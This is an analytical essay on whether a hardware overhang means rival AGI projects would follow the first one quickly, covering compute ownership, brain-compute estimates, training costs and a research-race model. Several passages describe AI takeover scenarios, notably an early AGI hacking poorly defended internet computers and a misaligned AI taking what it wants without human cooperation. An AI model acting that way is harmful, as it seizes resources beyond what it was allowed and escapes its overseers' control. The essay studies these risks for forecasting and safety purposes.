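# Hardware overhang as a reason to expect rival AGI projects close behind

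## The argument and what it assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The people who wrote about its dangers in the 2000s and 2010s had no such system to study, and they disagreed about what was delaying it. Some forecasters, of whom Ray Kurzweil was the best known, focused on computing power (compute, for short) and extrapolated its growth. Others thought the main obstacle was a lack of ideas. They expected that somebody would one day have the decisive insight into how to program a mind, and that universities, companies and homes would already have the computers to run it. This situation is called a hardware overhang, meaning that enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody finds the software for them.

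Hardware overhang seemed to imply that the first project to reach AGI would have only a short lead. If the project succeeded because of a new idea, it would own little that its competitors lacked. They have computers too, so they could build AGI once they had the idea. The first project would therefore have little time to use its lead, whether to make its own system safe or to stop a reckless competitor.

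### A software problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the most persistent advocate of the view that AGI waits on ideas, co-founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) states the view in one sentence, as a suspicion: AI is probably a software problem that needs new insight, and Moore's Law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips, will not solve it. In *The Intelligence Explosion*, an extended abstract from about the same time, Salamon and Bostrom attributed the same suspicion to most AI researchers, though without a survey to back this up. The premise therefore began as a widely shared hunch among people close to the subject, which is weak evidence for it.

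Yudkowsky still held to it in 2016, when the journalist John Horgan interviewed him for a *Scientific American* blog. Two of his remarks in the interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, bear on rival projects. Asked how his expectations differed from Kurzweil's, Yudkowsky replied that nobody could time AI with Moore's Law, because "AI is a software problem." He also said that the only threshold he cared about was the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and that nobody could know whether that point was near or far, because there was no graph of progress towards it.

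The other remark came when Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he would do as King of the World. Yudkowsky imagined a Manhattan Project for AI on an island, with pay matching that of the top hedge funds, where researchers could work on parts of the AGI problem without their publications hastening the end of the world. Even then, he would be working to an unknown deadline. Without magical powers or an unshakeable regime, he could think of no law that would delay AI "for very long on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous."

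Yudkowsky's two remarks, that the bottleneck is software and that the hardware is everywhere, make up a good part of the case for expecting rivals. But he did not connect them. He made one when asked about forecasting and the other when asked about government, and he did not claim in either that a second project would follow the first within any particular time.

He also expected that the first project might be small. In a 2011 debate he used the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement", according to *Tracing the steps*, an essay on the history of these ideas. His opponent in that debate, and in a longer one on a blog in 2008, was Robin Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting an AI revolution like the agricultural and industrial ones, with many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades or centuries. The disagreement matters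 for rivals because, in Hanson's world, a follower would need a large share of thousands of small improvements rather than a single missing idea.

Most later work also dropped the assumption that AGI requires a missing idea. The funder Open Philanthropy published a model of AI progress in which developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up existing machine-learning methods. It leaves out the discovery of new paradigms. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, still defends the older picture. He expects a new kind of AI, modelled on the learning algorithms of the human brain, to overtake large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots) suddenly and with very little compute. He estimates that probably more than 95% of people who work on AI alignment, safety and governance instead see language models as lying on a continuous path to superintelligence.

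### Seven steps

The early texts rarely set out the whole argument about rivals. In full it runs:

1. AGI waits on software. Ideas are scarce and hardware is not.
2. By the time somebody finds the missing idea, many actors already own enough compute to use it.
3. The idea soon reaches those actors, whether they discover it for themselves, read about it or steal it.
4. So followers, meaning projects that reach AGI after the first one, come quickly. The calendar lead, which is the time between the first project reaching a capability and the next project reaching it, is short.
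5. The compute requirement, which is the least compute that suffices to build a given capability at a given date, keeps falling. So the number of possible followers grows.
6. One careless project is enough for catastrophe.
7. So whoever is first has little time.

The claim that followers come quickly depends on all three claims above it. A follower needs both the idea and the hardware. The claim that the compute requirement falls depends less on the others. It could hold even if AGI were hardware-limited, so that the first system used nearly all the compute its builders could afford. Poorer projects would still follow once the requirement fell to what they could afford, but the first project would have longer to prepare.

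Some of these steps come from published writing, and others are reconstructed. Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute plainly asserted that the obstacle to AGI is software. In his remark about ubiquitous computers, Yudkowsky comes close to saying that many actors will own enough compute, but he was talking about laws, and few actors might have enough computers even if computers were everywhere. The falling requirement is the fourth point in his later essay *AGI Ruin*. Readers mostly have to infer that the idea spreads soon and that followers therefore come quickly. Yudkowsky only hints at these steps in his discussion of the island, where keeping researchers from publishing makes sense only if publication would help others build AGI.

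Byrnes comes closest to making the whole argument in one text. He writes that once the new kind of AI is known and developed, tens of thousands of actors around the world will probably be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. He thinks progress toward this kind of AI comes from researchers who play with toy models and post their results publicly, and he considers regulating that work close to hopeless. This covers steps 1 to 3 and adds a number, which rests on his estimate of the compute required. He calls that estimate a guess and does not defend it in the essay.

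### Which overhang?

Step 2 relies on a hardware overhang, but the usual definition of the phrase does not quite support the step. *Hardware overhang* (AI Impacts, 2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems exists by the time somebody develops the software to run them. If the owners of that hardware turn it over to AI, then as soon as there is one powerful system there are probably a great many. AI Impacts contrasts this with a world where the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful AI is very expensive and stays rare for a while.

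In the definition, "many systems" means many copies, regardless of who owns them. The definition would still hold if one company owned every computer on Earth and ran a million AGIs with no rivals.

The early writers who used the phrase were mostly thinking about how fast the first AI might grow. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), from the debate with Hanson, describes a half-finished AGI running on a thousand processors and improving itself so slowly that the changes it already has in mind would take fifty years. So it studies the software of operating systems and routers, and takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 times the computing power makes improvement only ten times faster. That is still a large speed-up, and every later improvement then has 10,000 times as much hardware to act on. He also describes what he calls a subtler overhang.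 Processors of the day ran at about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so the right program might let a middling computer cluster think much faster than a person. In both cases the surplus goes to the first AI. If that AI did take over the internet's spare machines, its competitors would lose the hardware that step 2 assumes they have.

Salamon and Bostrom likewise used the hardware surplus to argue that change would be fast. They wrote that once the first AI exists, making another only requires copying software, and the population of digital minds can expand to fill the available hardware through purchase or hacking. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) summarised a talk he had given with Carl Shulman on the same theme. He described the result as many copies at once and a strong first-mover advantage, and did not claim that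 many rivals would follow.

The phrase has since picked up more meanings. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* says there is no consensus definition and recommends that people either avoid the term or define it each time. When the author asked some friends what it meant, the most common answer was that sufficient hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author rightly considers this definition useless. Given arbitrarily good methods, a human-level AI would need very little hardware, so "sufficient hardware" in that sense may have existed for decades, regardless of what anyone can build today. The author instead suggests that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. That definition is useful for describing how much further the leading laboratories could go, but it doesn't address whether a small outfit could follow them.

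Commenters on the post give the term other meanings. One would use it for the possibility that the world is one or a few easy insights away from building AGI with far less compute than the largest training runs to date. This commenter also suggests distinguishing an overhang before AGI, when someone finds an algorithm good enough to reach it without the biggest attainable training run, from an overhang after AGI, when the first clumsy design leaves a lot of room for improvement on the same hardware. Another commenter uses the term for, among other things, the chance that the breakthroughs come from people far from the compute frontier, "a couple hackers in a garage" rather than the top hundred labs.

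Some uses of "overhang" concern software more than hardware. In LessWrong's wiki entry *Computing Overhang*, the term means that new algorithms can use existing machines far more efficiently than older ones did, so an AGI might run on a small fraction of the easily available hardware. Such gaps can be large. For example, *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that modern chess algorithms are worth two orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years of progress, compared with older ones.

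The argument about rivals works only if, when the missing idea is found, many separate actors each control enough compute to build AGI with it. The garage version and the few-easy-insights version describe something close to this. The version about scaling up the largest runs does not, nor does any version about the room for improvement after the first AGI. A writer who establishes an overhang in the AI Impacts sense must still show that hardware sufficient for running AGI is also sufficient for building it, and that many actors have that hardware.

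### Building and running

Modern AI systems get their abilities from training, a long computation that adjusts the system to fit large amounts of data or experience. Running the finished system usually takes much less computation. Suppose that training an AGI takes 10 units of hardware for a few months, and that one finished copy runs on a hundredth of a unit. A project with 10 units can then run 1,000 copies on the day training ends. A project with one unit could run 100 copies if it were given the finished system or stole it, but it cannot train its own, at least not soon, because the same computation would take ten times as long.

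There are two kinds of follower. One builds its own system and needs enough compute to train it, while the other obtains a finished system and needs only the far smaller amount of compute to run it. The old argument is about followers who build, but the AI Impacts definition is about running a system, so it fits followers who copy one.

In the 2000s it was easy to overlook the difference between the hardware needed to train an AGI and the hardware needed to run one. If an AGI is a clever program that somebody writes, anyone who can run it has more or less the hardware to build it, and the hard part is working out the code. A reader of *Hard Takeoff* already objected in the comments that the working code would probably be small and that most of the mind would consist of a vast amount of numbers produced by learning, which is a fair description of the systems that came later. Byrnes asserts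 that human-level AGI at human speed would need something like one consumer gaming graphics card, both to train from scratch and to run. If he is right, hardware is no obstacle to anybody and the difference doesn't matter. But if training takes thousands of times more computation than running, as it does for the largest current systems, very few actors may be able to train an AGI even in a world with ample hardware to run a million copies.

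### The same surplus in one place or in many

The size of a hardware surplus doesn't determine how many actors have enough hardware to build an AGI. Suppose that building an AGI takes 10 units of compute and the world has 1,000, which is 100 times what one project needs. If one actor owns all 1,000 units, it can build an AGI and has a large surplus for further copies or experiments, and it has no rivals. If 100 actors own 10 units each, the total surplus is the same, but there are 100 possible AGI projects, none of them with hardware to spare.

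Let C_i be the compute of actor i and R the compute requirement. The total surplus is the sum of all the C_i divided by R. The number of possible projects is the number of actors for whom C_i is at least R. The total surplus sets only an upper limit on that number. With 1,000 units in total and a requirement of 10, there could be anywhere from 0 to 100 possible projects, and there would be none if a thousand people owned one unit each and could not pool them.

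The table applies the same arithmetic to a falling compute requirement, counting the actors able to build AGI alone under four ways of dividing the 1,000 units.

| Who owns the compute | Requirement 10 | Requirement 5 | Requirement 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor owns 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 actors own 10 each | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One owns 500, five own 50 each, 25 own 5 each, 125 own 1 each | 6 | 31 | 156 |
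| 1,000 actors own 1 each | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Lowering the requirement adds rivals only if other owners have hardware just below the old threshold. If there is only one owner, it adds none, however far the requirement falls. The lopsided third row is probably the most realistic of the four. The count there starts small and climbs steeply, as the companion claim about ever weaker actors describes. Better algorithms lower R, while cheaper chips raise the C_i of anyone who buys them, but the effect on the number of possible projects can be much the same.

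Ownership is a simplification here, since many organisations rent computing power by the hour. Yudkowsky's 2008 post already describes an AI renting a bigger cloud as an alternative to breaking into other people's machines. Renting lets a project without a data centre reach the threshold, but it also gives the data centre's owner some influence over who reaches it. The relevant figure is how much compute an actor can use on one project, and *Taboo "compute overhang"* rightly warns against using the global supply instead.

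### Careless projects and the time that remains

The first five steps would apply to any technology that is easy to copy. The sixth introduces the risk of catastrophe. In the Horgan interview, Yudkowsky said that outcomes are not good by default, and that good ones will take hard work that the key actors may have no immediate incentive to do. On his account, a sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong goals need not bargain with people, since it can take what it wants without their cooperation. If that is so, a single project that skips the hard work can cause a catastrophe for everyone.

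More followers then mean more chances that some project will be careless enough to cause the catastrophe. If, for illustration, each project has an independent 5% chance of being that careless, the risk is 5% with one project, about 40% with ten, and over 99% with a hundred. Independence is a large assumption. Followers who copy the first project's design may also copy its safety measures, in which case the hundredth project adds much less risk than the tenth. They may equally copy an unnoticed flaw, in which case the first project already carried most of the danger.

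The step also assumes that a latecomer can still do irreparable harm in a world that already contains the first project's AGI. Byrnes believes it can. He says that even if mediocre AGIs have spread across the world's chips for five years, a far more capable system that arrives afterwards will still be able to outbid or crush them all. That is plausible if the latecomer has the far more capable system. But the first project will also have had those five years, and unless it stopped improving its own system, that system may be the stronger of the two.

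So "little time" in the last step needs to be read carefully, because a short calendar lead can come with a very large capability lead, which is how much more the first project's systems can do than the next project's at a given moment. Byrnes thinks his new kind of AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in anywhere from no time at all to two years. At that pace, a rival six months behind might be too far behind to catch up. The writers who drew the urgent conclusion had in mind a first project that could not count on such a large capability lead. It would have to use its months for a pivotal act, which is an action, done with an early AGI, that lastingly stops others from building an unaligned one.

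## Would AGI arrive as a software breakthrough with compute to spare?

Hans Moravec, Ray Solomonoff and Vernor Vinge each argued that cheap computers would exceed the human brain in processing power within several decades. They thought the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades, and so probably before 2060. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, a conference paper that sets out the reasoning behind a hardware overhang, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what follows if the software takes much longer.

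In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg accepts that hardware will keep getting cheaper but doubts that cheaper hardware leads to good software. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence. Faster machines had helped in chess, text processing and computer vision, but better programs often brought larger jumps. He suspects that AI research has serial bottlenecks, because key insights are rare and each step has to wait for the results of experiments that take time to design and run. Ten thousand people working for one year would therefore probably not beat a thousand working for ten.

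If hardware is the limit, researchers will build the first human-level AI about as soon as anybody can afford the machines, on something like the largest supercomputer of the day. They will have little computing power left for more copies, and the system will grow only as fast as they can add hardware. If software is the limit, hardware will reach the necessary level and keep improving for years while researchers look for the missing insights. When they find them, the same budget will buy far more computing power than one AI needs.

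If the price of computing halves every d years, and the software comes T years after the hardware first sufficed, a given budget buys 2^(T/d) times the hardware needed. With a halving time of two years, a ten-year wait gives a factor of 32 and a twenty-year wait a factor of about 1,000. Sandberg concluded that an early singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence, would start gradually and a late one would be sharp. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth one. This makes early AI, built while hardware is still scarce, look safer than late AI. He suggested the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law, but questioned who would want to do that.

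Sandberg worried that most societies would be unprepared for a sharp singularity, that there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and that the advantage of being first would tempt projects to compromise on safety. He also had competitors in mind, since he wanted institutions that could limit arms races. But for rivals to be close behind the first project, the hardware would also have to be widely spread. A long wait helps spread it, because after twenty years an actor with a thousandth of the richest project's original budget can buy hardware that only the richest project could afford at the start.

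In the 2010 argument, Sandberg assumed that a hardware-limited project would have little room for extra copies, but this overlooks how much more computing power it takes to train a model than to run one copy. Meta trained the language model Llama 3 70B on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 can run that model at roughly 2,000 tokens (word fragments) a second. At 40 tokens a second for each copy, the training cluster could run 1.2 million copies. The number would be lower if the copies held long documents in memory, but even a hardware-limited AGI project could probably run many copies as soon as training ended.

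### What the brain seemed to show

The belief that hardware was already sufficient, or soon would be, rested mostly on the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. Moravec, a roboticist, compared the retina with computer-vision programs that did similar work and judged that about a billion instructions a second would match it. He then scaled up by the ratio of the brain's size to the retina's to get about 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. A decade earlier, he had estimated a tenth of that.

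Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, used several methods to estimate the answer. One method counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s), and multiplying the high ones gives 10^17. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at under 10%.

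A single H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at low precision, so by Carlsmith's central estimate one chip is enough to run a brain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the world's stock is around 20 million H100-equivalents. The table below divides that stock by four of Carlsmith's figures. It also multiplies each figure by 10^9 seconds, or about thirty years, as a crude guess at the computation a brain performs while growing into a skilled adult. For comparison, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI.

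| Brain's compute (FLOP/s) | Brains the world's AI chips could run | Operations in thirty years | Compared with Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 4 billion | 10^22 | 50,000 times less |
| 10^15 | 40 million | 10^24 | 500 times less |
| 10^17 | 400,000 | 10^26 | 5 times less |
| 10^21 | 40 | 10^30 | 2,000 times more |

If any of the first three rows is right, AGI is limited by software, because developers already have enough hardware to train a brain's worth of ability and lack only the method. Nobody has enough hardware on the last row's estimate. Carlsmith puts most of his probability well below that figure, which counts in favour of step 1.

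The figures support step 2 much less. A count of operations leaves out memory and communication between processors, and a brain's neurons are connected far more densely than the parts of a chip. A newborn brain also starts with a design that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find. Developers without that design must search for it or compensate with more training. So the estimates are good evidence that an efficient method exists, but they give no reason to expect the first one found to be nearly as efficient.

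### Buying progress with compute

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network called AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week, and it beat every rival in a leading image-recognition contest. This is about the best example of a small hardware overhang in AI history, because a small team combined neural networks, which were decades old, with cards that were already in shops.

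The surplus did not last, because other groups adopted the method, found that it worked better with more computation, and began to buy more. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which compounds to about 3,000-fold over five years. The growth comes from more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI has historically trained each whole-numbered generation of its GPT models with around 100 times the compute of the one before.

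Developers have behaved as if hardware were the limit. The best systems have come from projects that could pay for enormous training runs, and those projects kept spending more. Critics of the old argument reject step 1 on this evidence. They think the ideas needed for AGI are mostly known already or will be discovered bit by bit, and that progress depends on how much computation a developer can apply to them.

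Some evidence counts against their view. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, an exception to OpenAI's pattern. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect it lacked algorithmic improvements that other laboratories had made, which would suggest that a project with less insight can waste a great deal of hardware.

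Finding those improvements may itself take a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went to the final training runs behind released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, describes such experiments as essential before a laboratory commits to a large run. This complicates the old argument, which treats ideas and hardware as separate. If researchers find ideas by running thousands of compute-heavy experiments, then a shortage of ideas is partly a shortage of compute, and the projects that already have access to the most chips are best placed to find the next idea.

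Sandberg's serial bottleneck could still be real. An essay published by Epoch AI argues that research can be held back by a lack of inputs or by a lack of ways to divide the work and combine the results. Its author thinks the lack of inputs has usually mattered more, but that automated research could reverse this. That historical judgement counts against the 2010 paper's explanation of slow progress, though it is about technology in general and is not a measurement of AI.

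### Who could pay for a frontier run?

Even if a missing idea remains, step 2 also requires many separate actors to have enough hardware to use it. The AI industry now owns an immense amount of hardware, but Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use much of what they own for customers, advertising and recommendations. Because ownership differs from use, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. Its median estimates range from 1.7 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI to 0.6 million at SpaceXAI (the former xAI), with wide margins of error, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta.

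To turn these figures into a count of possible projects, suppose a developer wants to repeat a training run of Grok 4's size in 100 days. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run cluster might use 40% of that, so the run needs about 150,000 chips. The table shows how many such runs each developer could have done at once if it had stopped all other work. The last column gives the number for a run five times larger, since developers no longer disclose much about their biggest models and the largest known run may no longer be the largest.

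| User of compute | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Runs of Grok 4's size | Runs five times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 11 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 10 | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 7 | 1 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 6 | 1 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 4 | 0 |
| Everyone else | about 9.9 million | 65 | 13 |

The last row assumes the world had 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, which is Epoch AI's figure if chips take about three months to go from sale to use. Most of the world's AI compute was therefore outside the five leading developers, which is a large surplus in aggregate.

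But few of the other holders have 150,000 chips in one place and under one management. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle do, but they rent much of their hardware to customers, as Google does with the part of its fleet that DeepMind does not use. A few specialised cloud companies and the largest Chinese technology firms probably have that many as well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* groups Chinese companies into one category and leaves out smuggled chips, so it is hard to tell how many Chinese firms do. A reasonable estimate is that ten to twenty actors could do a training run of Grok 4's size on hardware they already control, and fewer than ten could do one five times larger.

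Counting by money gives a different answer. A run of 150,000 chips for 100 days takes 360 million chip-hours, which would cost $900 million at an assumed rent of $2.50 an hour. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's cost estimates, which spread the price of hardware over its working life. By these estimates, the most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4. Hundreds of corporations and dozens of governments could spend a billion dollars on something they badly wanted. It is less certain that they could rent the chips. Epoch reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30% in early 2026 because supply was tight, and a cloud company may prefer its established customers.

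The cost of one training run also understates the cost of a project. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Research staff are a further expense, which an earlier Epoch AI study put at 29–49% of development costs for models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Perhaps a dozen organisations can sustain such spending. A follower that already knows what works can skip most of the experiments and, according to Epoch AI, might replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost. So the number of possible followers ranges from about a dozen to a few hundred, depending on how much of the first project's knowledge reaches them.

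The lower figure could fall further. In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. Investment may not keep up for that long. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027, and at that scale a further doubling every year would require AI to speed up the whole economy. But as long as the two leaders grow faster than the rest, a growing share of the world's hardware goes to projects already at the frontier.

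### An efficient method found late

The compute record covers only one family of methods, so the old argument could still hold even if language models need vast data centres. If somebody later found a method that needed far less compute, the data centres already built for language models would immediately create a hardware overhang.

Byrnes defends this position in *Foom & Doom 1*. An AGI in his sense could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He expects language models will never do this, whatever developers add to them. He does not argue for that belief in the essay, but he says it should be clear quite soon whether he is right.

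Byrnes's positive case starts from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. The design of the whole brain has to be simple enough to fit into a rather small genome, yet that one design, without modification, was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody can yet say how the cortex works, despite decades of research, so he concludes that a very different and very powerful algorithm, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", remains to be found.

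Byrnes then argues that past trends cannot show how much compute such an algorithm would need. Even familiar methods scale differently. In 2020, OpenAI researchers plotted performance against model size for two kinds of language model, transformers and the older LSTMs, and got different curves. He expects his new paradigm to need a thousand times less training compute than language models used in 2022.

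Training might take more than the one gaming card he estimates, because he also expects it to last perhaps a couple of weeks. If a system running at human speed on one card needed twenty years of experience, as a person does, fitting that into two weeks would take about 500 cards working in parallel. At $2,000 each, the cards would cost about $1 million. A great many companies, universities and wealthy individuals could pay this, so his figure of tens of thousands of capable actors does not depend on training with only one card.

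The old argument's prediction of many rivals depends on an enormous gain in efficiency. A method ten times as efficient would cut the cost of the $900 million run in the previous calculation to $90 million, which would add many companies and governments but no hobbyists. A hundredfold gain would cut it to $9 million. Only at around a thousandfold would the cost fall below $1 million and the number of able actors reach the thousands. A smaller gain would still create an overhang for the owners of large data centres, who could run the new method many times over or at a much larger scale, but it wouldn't bring in as many rivals as the argument predicts.

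A common objection to Byrnes is that somebody would already have found a method this good, given the rewards. He admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in profitable fields, but offers some exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize. The lack of a proof so far doesn't show that the proof must be long or complicated. This is a fair answer to the claim that no such method can exist, but it doesn't raise the probability that one does, so his case still depends mostly on the argument from the cortex.

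### Clumsy versions first

A stronger objection is that even if a new paradigm is coming, somebody will have a worse form of it before anybody has the complete and efficient form. That version might need a thousand times more computation than a brain, but a company with a large cluster could still run it. Developers might also combine it with language models, making it part of the existing trend. On this view, at least a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger machine to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

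People who argue this way can agree with Yudkowsky and Byrnes that AGI depends on a new idea. They reject step 2, the claim that many actors can use the idea as soon as it appears. They think the first working AGI would still be limited by hardware, because its builders would have used brute force to make up for their incomplete understanding. Small projects could follow only later, as the method improved.

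Byrnes doesn't think the clumsy stage will last. He expects a brain-like system to do nothing impressive until its designers have almost finished it, and then to need perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence. The *AI 2027* scenario, in which language models get there, allows for millions of person-years. Byrnes can't see what would slow progress once a brain-like system is almost finished. If researchers did get stuck, they could draw on some 100,000 papers about the details of the brain, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang".

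Language models are a poor precedent for this. Their basic method is also simple enough that a short guide could explain most of it, yet developers needed years to get from the first transformers to useful assistants. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes answers that language models had a long run of algorithmic improvements partly because they rely on huge amounts of data and compute, and that a brain-like system would not. That may be right, but it assumes that a brain-like system would need little compute, which is itself disputed.

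Evolution is a poor precedent too. It works by small changes that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts, each useful on its own. If so, researchers who find half of them should have something that already works to some degree. Researchers who copy the brain could be an exception. An engineer who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though inventors developed the engine through a series of cruder ones that did run. But most AI researchers work by trial and error, so they would be more likely to pass through cruder versions of the algorithm.

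Chess had a hardware overhang of the kind the early writers imagined. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 on a supercomputer, but according to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the modern program Stockfish reaches the same playing strength on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. People therefore had the hardware for a champion-level program at home three years before the match, but lacked the software. The first machine to win was still expensive, because IBM did not wait for someone to discover a more efficient program. *Measuring hardware overhang* also finds that chess programs built on neural networks run less well on old machines than classical ones do, so the overhang may be smaller for methods that learn.

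Chess is one narrow game, and brute force might not make up for a missing insight about general intelligence. Byrnes's scenario requires that it can't, and that the insight immediately makes AI around a thousand times more efficient. Both are possible, but without them the first AGI and its first followers are more likely to come from the dozen or so organisations with very large clusters.

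## How a second project would get the missing idea

After somebody else finds the missing idea for AGI, a university with a hall full of graphics cards still has to learn the idea and turn it into a working system. The old argument assumes that the idea quickly reaches the other owners of hardware (step 3) and that they soon get it working, so followers come quickly (step 4).

### Three delays

A second project may have to wait for the idea, for enough compute, and for the months it takes to build and train its system. It can buy chips while looking for the idea, but it can't start training until it has both. A hardware overhang removes only the wait for compute. If the idea stays secret for ten years and nobody else finds it, rivals stay ten years behind, however many computers they own.

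A simple model, with made-up figures, shows how much the number of rivals matters. Suppose that when the first project completes its AGI, n rivals have enough hardware but none of them has the idea. Each searches independently and would need M months on average to find it. The search times follow an exponential distribution, which means that a rival's chance of success in the coming month is the same however long it has been looking. Whoever finds the idea first then needs b months to build and train. With n rivals at work, the first success comes after M/n months on average, so

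expected calendar lead = M/n + b.

With M = 36 and b = 3, the expected lead is 15 months with three rivals, 4.2 months with thirty, and 3.4 months with a hundred. Going from thirty rivals to a hundred makes little difference because the lead can't fall below b, the time it takes to build. If the method needed a year of training, the lead would be at least a year however many rivals there were.

Economists have modelled research races in much this way for decades. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on whether AI developers could agree to slow down, lists Loury (1979) and Lee and Wilde (1980) among the early examples. In those models, firms choose how much to spend. The illustration leaves that choice out, although rivals might well spend more once they hear that someone has succeeded.

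The lead also varies widely around this average. With three rivals, it is under 4.3 months one time in ten and over 30 months one time in ten, so a project could not safely count on having 15 months. The rivals may also start searching during the first project's three months of building, in which case one of them may have the idea before the first AGI is complete. Since every project needs the same three months to build, the lead then depends only on the difference in search time, and its expected length falls to M/n. That is 12 months with three rivals and about five weeks with thirty.

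The formula treats thirty rivals as thirty separate chances, but AI researchers read the same papers and learn from the same teachers. If one group dismisses the right approach, most of the others may dismiss it too. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that all the rivals share such a blind spot, and that if they do, they need five years on average to find the idea, however many rivals there are. The expected lead over thirty rivals then rises from 4.2 months to about 16. The actual lead would still be under six months about three times in four, so the first project could not rely on the blind spot.

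An idea may also be hard to rediscover. If each rival would take thirty years on average to find it, the first of thirty rivals to do so would take a year on average, and the lead would again be 15 months.

### One insight or thousands

In the model, AGI is missing only one idea. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2008 about whether this would be true, in posts that MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

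Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anybody what computers could do for people, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubts that the trouble was a missing insight. He thinks that even traveling forward in time to see modern software would not have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

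Hanson then listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors can find out about each other's work, or when they build to common standards and can easily use what they find out. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, while far more competitors survived the rise of farming and industry. He attributes the difference mainly to information leaking more easily than it once did. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added, among other things, that competitors are likelier to share information if they have similar values and don't see themselves as racing for the Holy Grail.

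So Yudkowsky and Hanson largely agreed on what would decide the matter, but disagreed about what AI would be like. Yudkowsky argued that AI projects would find it hard to share even if they wanted to. If two AIs of different designs learn what an apple is, each stores the concept in a form the other can't read, so a new AI will usually find it easier to relearn everything than to import it. Hanson replied that most new technologies start out with many different designs and then settle on a standard one, and that groups sharing improvements to the standard design usually beat loners who start from nothing.

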